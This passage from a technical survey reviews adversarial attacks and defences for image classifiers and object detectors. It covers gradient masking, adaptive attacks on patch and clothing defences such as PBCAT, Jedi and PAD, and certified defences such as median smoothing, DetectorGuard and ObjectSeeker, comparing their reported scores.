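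One defence that Athalye and colleagues examined randomly rescales and pads each image. Its developers had reported 32.8 per cent accuracy under their strongest attack, which used a small, fixed set of random choices, and had dismissed a wider search as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging over the random choices, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

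Averaging over many choices makes an attack slower, but Athalye and colleagues don't count this as protection, because a model is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. By that standard, the 10% more computation that an attacker needed against KDAT is hardly a defence.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018, all of which were claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not improve on the published attacks against them. One of the two, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

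Adversarial training may not make a classifier robust if masked gradients weaken the attack used in training. One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, converts each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, a step that has no usable gradient. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to reach 80 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but the classifier had only learned to resist a weak attack. A stronger attack lowered accuracy to 30 per cent, below the 47 per cent for adversarial training alone.

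### Signs that the search has failed

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

- An attack in one step does more damage than an attack in many small steps.
- An attacker without access to the model does more damage than one with full access.
- The attack still fails on some images when it may change the pixels without limit.
- Random guessing finds harmful images where the gradient search finds none.
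- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

It is a sign that an attack's search is failing if a weaker attack matches or beats a stronger one, or if an unlimited attack falls short of complete success. Thermometer encoding showed the first of these signs. Adversarial images computed on a different model lowered its accuracy to 67 per cent, whereas its developers' white-box attack had lowered it only to 80 per cent.

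A defence can show none of the five signs and still obfuscate gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Their counterexample adds random noise to a classifier's weights. On 100 classes from ImageNet, with adversarial training at a budget of 4/255, the noise raised accuracy under a ten-step attack from 50.9 to 60.6 per cent. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5 per cent, so the classifier would have been more robust without the noise. They recommend adding such averaging to the checks, but warn that even this may miss some cases.

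A defence can fail even if its developers tested it with an adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences that had been tested this way in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. A high score under adaptive attack therefore depends partly on how much effort went into the attack.

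### Patches and clothing optimised against each defence

In the widest comparison of this kind for object detectors, Li and colleagues tested PBCAT and ten other defences, attacking each with full knowledge of how it worked. PBCAT trains the detector on partial patches and a faint perturbation together, while the others leave the detector's training unchanged or add a patch class to it. The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP50 for detecting people. EPGF, one of the ten, suppresses suspicious areas of the image, and FNC, another, limits unusually large feature values inside the detector.

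| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| UDF | 19.3 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| LGS | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| PatchZero | 38.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Ad-YOLO | 39.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| EPGF | 43.2 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| APE | 47.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| FNC | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| SAC | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training on whole-image attacks | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
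| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Several defences still gave a real benefit against the square AdvPatch, but none of the ten scored more than 6.0 against either of the two clothing textures. PBCAT scored 60.2 and 56.4 against those textures.

Li and colleagues' commentary differs slightly from their table in two places, though neither affects PBCAT's lead. They write that SAC, with 57.1, was the best defence against AdvPatch among those without adversarial training, but Jedi scored 64.4. They also write that whole-image training outperformed all of these defences, which is true for the clothing attacks but not for AdvPatch, where both SAC and Jedi scored higher.

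LGS and UDF scored lower than no defence. They may make the detector easier to attack, or the search may have happened to find a better patch against them. In the second case, the undefended detector's 37.3 is not its true worst case either. Since the searches are this uneven, a difference of a few points between two defences means little.

PBCAT's own scores are more trustworthy than most in one respect. It adds no processing step before the detector, so the attacker can use the full gradient without approximation. In a test that bears on gradient masking, Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR with PBCAT, computed an AdvPatch on each, and tried every patch on all three. They conclude that patches from another detector did less harm than patches computed on the target itself. If the rows of their table are the targets, which this conclusion requires, Faster R-CNN scored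 77.6 against its own patch and 80.7 and 83.1 against the others, while FCOS scored 58.0 against its own and 80.0 and 79.3 against the others. One would expect this pattern if the direct attack was working.

The scores are still upper bounds, because Li and colleagues kept the three attacks' original settings instead of tuning them to PBCAT. They were also comparing their own method with its rivals, so they had more reason to look for weaknesses in the rivals.

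### What APDE's adaptive tests found

The APDE benchmark includes adaptive attacks on the same nine defences that it timed and tested on clean images. When a defence's developers had already used an adaptive attack, Zheng and colleagues copied it. They designed the other attacks themselves.

| Defence | Adaptive attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | From its developers | Easily bypassed |
| NutNet | From its developers | More affected than DIFFender |
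| DIFFender | From its developers | Less affected than NutNet |
| Zmask, Jedi | From their developers | Relatively robust |
| Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard | Search also lowers the defence's own output | Affected |
| LGS | Search also favours smooth patches | Easily bypassed |
| PAD | Patch must fit in with its surroundings | Largely unaffected |

"Relatively robust" means that a defence's score fell little, not that the score was high. Zmask and Jedi had both averaged lower scores than SAC against patches designed without regard to the defence, so they had less to lose.

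The results for SAC are the most puzzling, because Zheng and colleagues found it easy to bypass, yet Li and colleagues measured 57.1 under an adaptive attack, the second-highest score among the ten defences without a specially trained detector. The results may differ partly because the attacks involved different amounts of effort. Both studies tested Faster R-CNN, so we can compare the AP50 points each defence added in APDE's ordinary tests, where the patches weren't designed to beat the defence, with the points it added in Li and colleagues' adaptive test with AdvPatch.

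| Defence | Gain when the attack ignored it | Gain under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 39.4 | 9.7 |
| LGS | 34.2 | −13.2 |
| Ad-YOLO | 26.4 | 1.7 |
| Jedi | 21.7 | 27.1 |
| SAC | 19.4 | 19.8 |

The comparison is rough because APDE averages over several attacks, the photographs differ, and the two studies built LGS and Ad-YOLO differently. NAPGuard, LGS and Ad-YOLO lost most or all of their benefit once the attacker took them into account, as expected, but SAC and Jedi lost none. For SAC, the most likely explanation is that Li and colleagues' attack made poor use of information about the defence, since Zheng and colleagues bypassed SAC easily. The same could be true of Jedi, which Li and colleagues ran from Matlab code without explaining whether or how they obtained gradients through it.

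Effort can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues, who developed SAC, also attacked it together with the detector, and mAP was only 5 points below the clean score. Zheng and colleagues say they replicated that attack, but SAC did much worse in their test, and they don't explain why. Their patches have to work on any photograph of a person, while Liu and colleagues optimised a new patch for each image. The two attacks may therefore have given SAC's U-Net quite different patterns to detect, and SAC is known to miss patches unlike those in its training data.

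The studies also differ in how much of the person the attack covers. Zheng and colleagues included patterns from AdvTexture but pasted them on as patches, and they leave attacks printed on clothes to future work. Li and colleagues rendered a person dressed in the texture, which they optimised on 376 background scenes and tested on 130 others. This difference explains why Jedi was relatively robust in Zheng and colleagues' study but scored 2.3 and 0.7 in Li and colleagues'. The area covered seems to matter more here than whether the attack was adapted to the defence, since the clothes that Zhang and colleagues optimised with no defence in mind had already defeated Jedi and SAC in rendered images.

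### Is PAD robust, or only hard to attack?

Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's result to its use of the Segment Anything Model, a large and complex network, and to its reliance on differences in meaning between parts of the image. They argue that both make it difficult to optimise a patch with gradients. But this explanation is a reason to doubt the result, since a defence that resists attack because its gradients are hard to use fits the definition of gradient masking.

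Their test of PAD was also weaker than their tests of NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO. They regarded PAD's gradients as impossible to trace, so they did not optimise a patch against PAD's output. They only required the patch to match its surroundings in meaning and appearance, on the theory that PAD would then fail to detect it. PAD's success shows that this disguise doesn't work, but it is little evidence of how PAD would perform against a patch optimised to defeat it.

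A direct search might well be possible, because the Segment Anything Model is a neural network and has gradients. The obstacles are more likely to be simple steps in the rest of PAD, which recompresses the image as a JPEG, keeps the hottest fifth of the pixels, and removes a region if more than half of it is hot. These are rounding steps and thresholds, the kind of operation that Athalye and colleagues replaced with an approximation. The simplest approximation would be a poor one here because it assumes that the defence leaves the image nearly unchanged, while PAD paints the suspected patch black, exactly where the attacker needs a gradient. A tester would have to find a better substitute, and it is an open question whether one would work.

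PAD's slowness also makes it harder to test against attacks designed to beat it. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so running it at every step of a 1,000-step search on a single photograph would take more than eight hours. SAC takes 0.044 seconds per image and would add 44 seconds to the same search. An attacker who wants only one good patch can still wait the eight hours for PAD.

PAD may still be somewhat robust, because a patch that has to resemble its surroundings to escape it may do less harm. To check this, Zheng and colleagues could have tested the disguised patches on the undefended detector. If the patches were still powerful there and PAD removed them, that would be evidence of PAD's robustness. If they did little harm even without PAD, then either the restriction greatly weakens the attack or the search for patches was poor.

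The same doubt applies to DIFFender. Zheng and colleagues consider it harder to attack because its diffusion model makes random choices, but averaging over those choices is the standard way to attack a randomised defence. Wang and colleagues rightly assume that an attacker facing APEX, a newer patch remover, has the detector and the defence's code and data. But APEX also uses thresholds and the Segment Anything Model, so a failed attack on it would need the same scrutiny.

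### Why evading Jedi weakens a patch

There is a better argument for Jedi and Zmask, and it does not depend on gradients being hard to use:

1. To mislead a detector from a small area, a patch has to pack a lot of influence into that area.
2. This leaves a trace. Jedi looks for it in the pixels, as high entropy, and Zmask in the detector's features, as unusually large values.
3. An attacker can suppress the trace, but the patch then loses much of its influence.

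The attacker therefore has to choose between a strong patch that the defence detects and a weaker one that it misses. This differs from gradient masking because the attacker's search does find patches that escape the defence, but those patches do less harm.

In *Jedi*, Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) found that the average entropy of adversarial patches was at least 30 per cent higher than that of natural images. They also tracked one patch while an attack optimised it. The patch began as a plain square, soon passed the average entropy of natural images, and ended close to random noise, which has the highest entropy possible. When they limited the entropy during optimisation, the patches evaded the Jedi defence but lost much of their effect.

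Jedi sets its threshold at

μ + (w₁ + w₂)σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images, w₁ reflects how cautious the user wants to be, and w₂ adjusts for the image at hand. If μ is 5 bits, σ is 0.8 and the two weights add up to 1, the threshold is 5.8. A patch 30 per cent above the clean average has 6.5 bits, so Jedi marks it. To escape, the attacker has to give up at least 0.7 bits.

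Natural images vary a lot, so the two ranges overlap, and a patch can be effective without standing out. Jedi located 93 per cent of ordinary patches in a set of indoor photographs, but only 39 per cent of naturalistic ones in the outdoor Inria photographs. The busier outdoor scenes may account for part of the drop. LGS, usually the weaker method in Tarchoun and colleagues' tests, located 73 per cent of the naturalistic patches. Jedi still restored up to 76 per cent of the detections that naturalistic patches had suppressed, so again protection didn't require an accurate mask.

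The argument's first premise limits it to small areas. If entropy is a rough measure of how much information each pixel carries, a patch of 50 by 50 pixels at 6.5 bits per pixel carries 16,250 bits. A garment that covers 20,000 pixels could carry nearly as much at 0.8 bits per pixel, far below any threshold Jedi would use. Real adversarial textures are much busier than that, so Jedi may well mark parts of them. But repainting a whole garment removes most of the person, leaving the detector little to find. Either way, the attacker no longer has to choose between a strong pattern and a hidden one.

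Li and colleagues did not test Zmask, but they did test FNC and APE, which also look for abnormal feature values. AP50 fell from 53.0 under AdvPatch to about 6 under both clothing textures with FNC, and from 47.9 to below 1 with APE. PBCAT does not need to find or remove the pattern, which may be why it is the only one of these defences to detect most of the people wearing either texture.

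## Defences with guarantees and what they assume

The scores of PBCAT and the other defences described so far come from tests against particular attacks, and a better attack could lower them. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every change to the image in a stated set Δ, such as every possible pattern on one small square. The proof also covers attacks invented later, provided the changes they make lie within Δ.

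The proof doesn't cover changes outside Δ. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody can certify robustness against an attacker with unknown or unlimited abilities. So although a certified defence doesn't depend on examples of attacks, its designers still have to choose realistic limits on the attacker.

A certified score is a lower bound on robustness, because no attack within Δ can lower the result below it. Earlier sections report scores under particular attacks, which are only upper bounds.

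### Median smoothing

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, presented what they believe to be the first certified defence for object detectors. It covers whole-image perturbations with a total length ‖δ‖₂ below 0.36, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The system processes an image as follows:

1. **Add noise.** It makes 2,000 copies of the image and adds different random noise to each, with a standard deviation of 0.25.
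2. **Detect.** A denoising network cleans each copy, and an ordinary detector then finds the objects in it.
3. **Match the boxes.** The system groups boxes by label and by position in a 3 by 3 grid, then sorts them, so that boxes for the same car line up across copies.
4. **Take the median.** It outputs the median of each box coordinate, and treats the label as one more coordinate.

The guarantee comes from a property of Gaussian noise. A permitted attack shifts the image by at most 0.36, which is 1.44 standard deviations of the noise. If something happens in a share p of the noisy copies of the clean image, it happens in at least

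Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − 1.44)

of the noisy copies of the attacked image, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. For p = 92.5 per cent, the result is 50 per cent. Suppose the left edge of a car's box is at or below pixel 105 in 92.5 per cent of the clean copies. After any permitted attack it is still there in at least half of them, so the median can't rise above 105. By the same reasoning, the median can't fall below the value that 7.5 per cent of the clean copies fall below. The more the copies agree, the closer together these two limits are.

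An average would give a much weaker guarantee. If a coordinate averages 208 in an image 416 pixels wide, the corresponding formula guarantees only that the average stays between 31 and 385 under attack, even if all the copies agree. The formula uses only the average and the range of possible values, so its bounds have to account for extreme outliers.

Chiang and colleagues count a detection as certified if no permitted attack can change its label and every box within the limits overlaps the true one by more than 0.5. They estimate the limits from a finite sample, so each limit holds with 99.999 per cent confidence.

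On MS-COCO, smoothing lowered YOLOv3's AP50 on clean images from 48.7 to 31.9, and the certified AP50 was 4.2. With Faster R-CNN, clean AP50 fell from 50.5 to 29.9, and the certified AP50 was 1.5. The system also runs the detector 2,000 times per image, which would take 100 seconds at 50 milliseconds a run.

These low scores are for a very small budget. A perturbation with a total length of 0.36, spread evenly over a 416 by 416 image, changes each pixel value by about an eighth of one level. The usual budget of 8 levels per value allows a total length of about 23, more than 60 times as much.

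Chiang and colleagues also attacked the smoothed detector with DAG, which reduced recall by 1.1 per cent. They conclude that the certified score is probably far below the detector's true robustness. But their attack estimated each gradient from only five random samples, so a more thorough attack might have reduced recall further. *COMMIT* (2024) later applied median smoothing to three-dimensional boxes from systems that combine several sensors.

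### DetectorGuard: an alarm for missing objects

Median smoothing offers no protection against patches. Turning a single pixel value from black to white is already a change of length 1, and a patch of 50 by 50 pixels that shifts every value by half the range has a length of 43. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) therefore takes a different approach to patches that hide objects, running an ordinary detector alongside a second network that is less accurate but harder for a patch to mislead.

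Each feature in the second network depends on only 33 by 33 pixels. On a 416 by 416 image, the network computes a grid of 48 by 48 features, spaced 8 pixels apart. A patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8 features in each direction, or 64 of the 2,304. In a standard ResNet-50, one feature can depend on 483 by 483 pixels, so a small patch can influence the whole grid.

The second network adds up the evidence for objects in small windows and produces a rough map of where objects are. It replaces negative evidence with zero. A patch can therefore erase the evidence in the features it affects, but it can't cancel evidence from the others. DetectorGuard then compares the map with the detector's boxes:

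- If the map shows a cluster of evidence that no box explains, DetectorGuard raises an alarm.
- If the detector reports a box where the map shows nothing, DetectorGuard keeps the box, because the second network often misses objects.

To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal consider every position of the patch and set all the features it could affect to zero. If the map still shows a cluster inside the object's true box each time, no pattern on the patch can remove that cluster, so the system will either report at least part of the object or raise an alarm. They don't need to search through patterns, because they assume that the patch does the most damage it can to the map.

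Against one patch of 32 by 32 pixels (0.6 per cent of the image), with YOLOv4 as the detector, the defence certified 24.6 per cent of objects in PASCAL VOC when the patch was far from the object and 7.5 per cent when it was on the object. On MS-COCO the figures were 10.1 and 1.9 per cent. Clean mAP fell only from 92.9 to 92.4 on PASCAL VOC and from 73.6 to 73.4 on MS-COCO. With two graphics cards, the time per image on PASCAL VOC rose from 54.0 to 54.2 milliseconds. Using one card roughly doubles it.

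The more serious drawback is false alarms. At the settings used for certification, DetectorGuard raised one on 4.0 per cent of clean PASCAL VOC images and 1.6 per cent of clean MS-COCO images. At 30 frames a second, a 4 per cent rate would mean 72 false alarms a minute. An attacker could probably also trigger alarms deliberately, because the network limits how far a patch can lower the evidence for an object but not how far the patch can raise it.

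### ObjectSeeker: looking at half the image at a time

ObjectSeeker returns boxes instead of alarms and needs no second network. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, masks each side of each line in turn, and runs an ordinary detector on each of the 120 masked images. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of its two masks hides the patch completely, whatever the patch's size, shape or pattern. The detector then receives only clean pixels and may still recognise the visible part of the object.

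ObjectSeeker also runs the detector on the full image. On a clean photograph this produces many duplicate boxes, so it discards a box from a masked image if a box of the same class from the full image covers more than 60 per cent of it. It then merges similar boxes among those that remain.

This step could let an attacker back in, because a patch can influence the boxes from the full image. The proof shows how much of the object must survive. Let g be the true box and m a box of the correct class from a half without the patch. Any box that causes ObjectSeeker to discard m must cover more than

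(0.6 × area of m − area of m outside g) / area of g

of the object. Suppose g covers 10,000 pixels and m covers 5,000, of which 1,000 lie outside the object. A box that replaces m must cover more than (3,000 − 1,000) / 10,000 = 20 per cent of the object. If ObjectSeeker doesn't discard m, it outputs m or a larger box that contains it. Either way, the object can't disappear completely.

Xiang and colleagues certify an object if they find such a box m for every possible patch position. The table shows the percentage of objects that each of the two patch defences certifies on the same detector, YOLOR, with a square patch that covers 1 per cent of the image. The settings are those at which the detector finds 80 per cent of objects in clean PASCAL VOC images and 60 per cent in clean MS-COCO images. "Far" means a gap of more than a tenth of the image's height and width, and "on the object" includes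 partial overlap. DetectorGuard can't certify labels, so the middle column ignores them too.

| Dataset and patch position | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker, any label | ObjectSeeker, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, far | 32.7 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| PASCAL VOC, close | 25.1 | 49.8 | 46.7 |
| PASCAL VOC, on the object | 12.0 | 21.5 | 18.0 |
| MS-COCO, far | 13.7 | 44.6 | 41.5 |
| MS-COCO, close | 8.0 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
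| MS-COCO, on the object | 3.0 | 18.1 | 15.5 |

Xiang and colleagues found the same certified share for a patch that may be anywhere as for a patch on the object. The certified shares for someone who wears a patch are therefore 18.0 and 15.5 per cent. With the correct label certified, clean mAP fell from 94.3 to 92.9 on PASCAL VOC and from 70.3 to 69.3 on MS-COCO.

ObjectSeeker is slow unless the user has a lot of hardware. A version with 10 lines in each direction took 771 milliseconds per image on one graphics card and 117 on eight. Halving the images' width and height cut the eight-card time to 40 milliseconds and barely lowered the certified share. The version with 30 lines runs the detector about three times as often.

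The certificate is weak because, by default, it accepts any box that overlaps the object, even one around a pedestrian's foot or the whole image. Under this rule, 82.3 per cent of objects in road scenes from KITTI were certified against distant patches, more than the 80 per cent that the detector found in clean images under the usual overlap rule. A stricter version requires an IoU above 0.5, but it covers only patches far from the object. It certified 48.3 per cent of objects on PASCAL VOC and 37.8 per cent on MS-COCO.

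Users of the deployed system also can't tell which objects the guarantee protects, because the certification procedure needs the true bounding boxes. Xiang and colleagues therefore run it on a labelled test set, and the 18.0 per cent estimates how often the guarantee will hold on similar photographs.

### Why NutNet's higher score does not make it safer

Zheng and colleagues' APDE benchmark compared both certified patch defences, ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard, with uncertified ones such as NutNet. With one T-SEA patch on YOLOv3, AP50 for people was 32.2 without a defence, 69.2 with ObjectSeeker, 68.5 with DetectorGuard and 87.4 with NutNet. On Faster R-CNN, it was 71.5, 70.6 and 86.1 with the same three defences, respectively.

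None of these scores is certified. T-SEA does not account for defences, so NutNet's 87.4 is an upper bound on its worst-case score, and adaptive attacks in the same study reduced NutNet's protection. NutNet has no proven lower bound above zero. ObjectSeeker's 69.2 is also an upper bound, but ObjectSeeker comes with a proof that some objects will still be detected under every attack within the assumed limits.

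AP50 also understates how well the certified defences meet their guarantees. If DetectorGuard correctly raises an alarm and returns no boxes, AP50 counts every person in the image as missed, unless the tester makes a special rule for alarms. ObjectSeeker may find only the upper half of a person, which satisfies its certificate but may fall below AP50's overlap threshold of 0.5.

The comparison doesn't show that ObjectSeeker is safer either. NutNet might withstand most attacks even though nobody has proved that it does, and ObjectSeeker's certificate doesn't cover most objects when the patch is on them. On this evidence, NutNet is the better choice for a user who expects only patches like T-SEA, but the figure of 87.4 is a poor guide to how it would perform against an attacker who studies the defence.

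### The number, size and position of patches

ObjectSeeker's standard guarantee covers one patch. If an attacker puts stickers in the top left and bottom right corners, both parts of the image contain a sticker wherever the dividing line is. Xiang and colleagues therefore also tried masks in pairs. Their 40 masks form 820 combinations, so the amount of computation rises steeply. With two patches of 0.5 per cent each, they report certified shares of 51.7 per cent for distant patches and 5.1 per cent for patches on the object. They checked only 200 images and one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, so these figures are estimates, not complete proofs.

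Zheng and colleagues say that ObjectSeeker needs explicit limits on the number and size of patches. Its certificate does, but the system can run without being given the size. A larger patch barely changes the certified share when the patch is away from the object. When the patch is on the object, the share falls as the patch grows, because every mask that hides the patch also hides more of the object. Small objects are particularly hard to protect. In MS-COCO, 47.2 per cent of objects cover less than 1 per cent of the image, so a patch of that size can hide them completely.

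These guarantees do not usefully cover adversarial clothing. A jacket on a person near the camera may cover much more of the image than the 1 per cent limit. On a distant person it may fit within that limit, but a mask that removes the jacket also removes most of the person, so the certificate fails.

Xiang and colleagues exclude patches that cover an entire object, arguing that nobody can detect something completely invisible. This is reasonable for a sign held in front of a person, but less so for adversarial clothing, because people can still see the wearer.

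The patch certificates also cover only attacks that hide objects. An attacker may still be able to add false boxes, which would lower precision without breaking the guarantee. Median smoothing handles false boxes better because its certified AP50 counts the largest number of boxes an attack could produce.

### Proofs for very small detectors

More recent work tries to prove properties of the detector network itself, without thousands of noisy copies or masks. One technique, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with the range the attacker can reach and follows these ranges through the layers. If a feature is 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, it must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The true range may be narrower, because a and b often depend on the same pixels and can't reach their extremes together. The excess width tends to grow with each layer, so the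 final range in a deep network may be too wide to prove anything.

Lébé and colleagues describe a runway detector that Nirala and Sarkar recently trained and certified in this way. It is a modified YOLOv2 that works on crops of 128 by 128 pixels, and the certificate covers perturbations of the whole image that change each pixel by no more than a set limit. Lébé and colleagues, whose own constrained detectors have no certificate, judge that such methods do not yet work for large detectors and datasets.

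The international competition for neural network verification software also uses small images and a reduced detector. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a YOLO task with images of 52 by 52 pixels, which have 1/64 as many pixels as a 416 by 416 image. The software must prove that, under every permitted perturbation, at least one box with sufficient confidence still predicts the same object. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses a YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone than the original. For full-size detectors such as YOLOX, *ROSAR* (2024) describes formal verification as infeasible in most cases with limited computing resources.

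Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that is easy to confuse with a certificate against attacks. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies it to YOLO detectors to measure uncertainty in a runway's position. The method typically uses a set of labelled images to calculate how much to enlarge each box so that it contains the true object in, say, 90 per cent of cases. This works at full size because the guarantee is an average over new images of the same kind. Attackers deliberately produce images of a different kind, so the 90 per cent rate is not guaranteed under attack.
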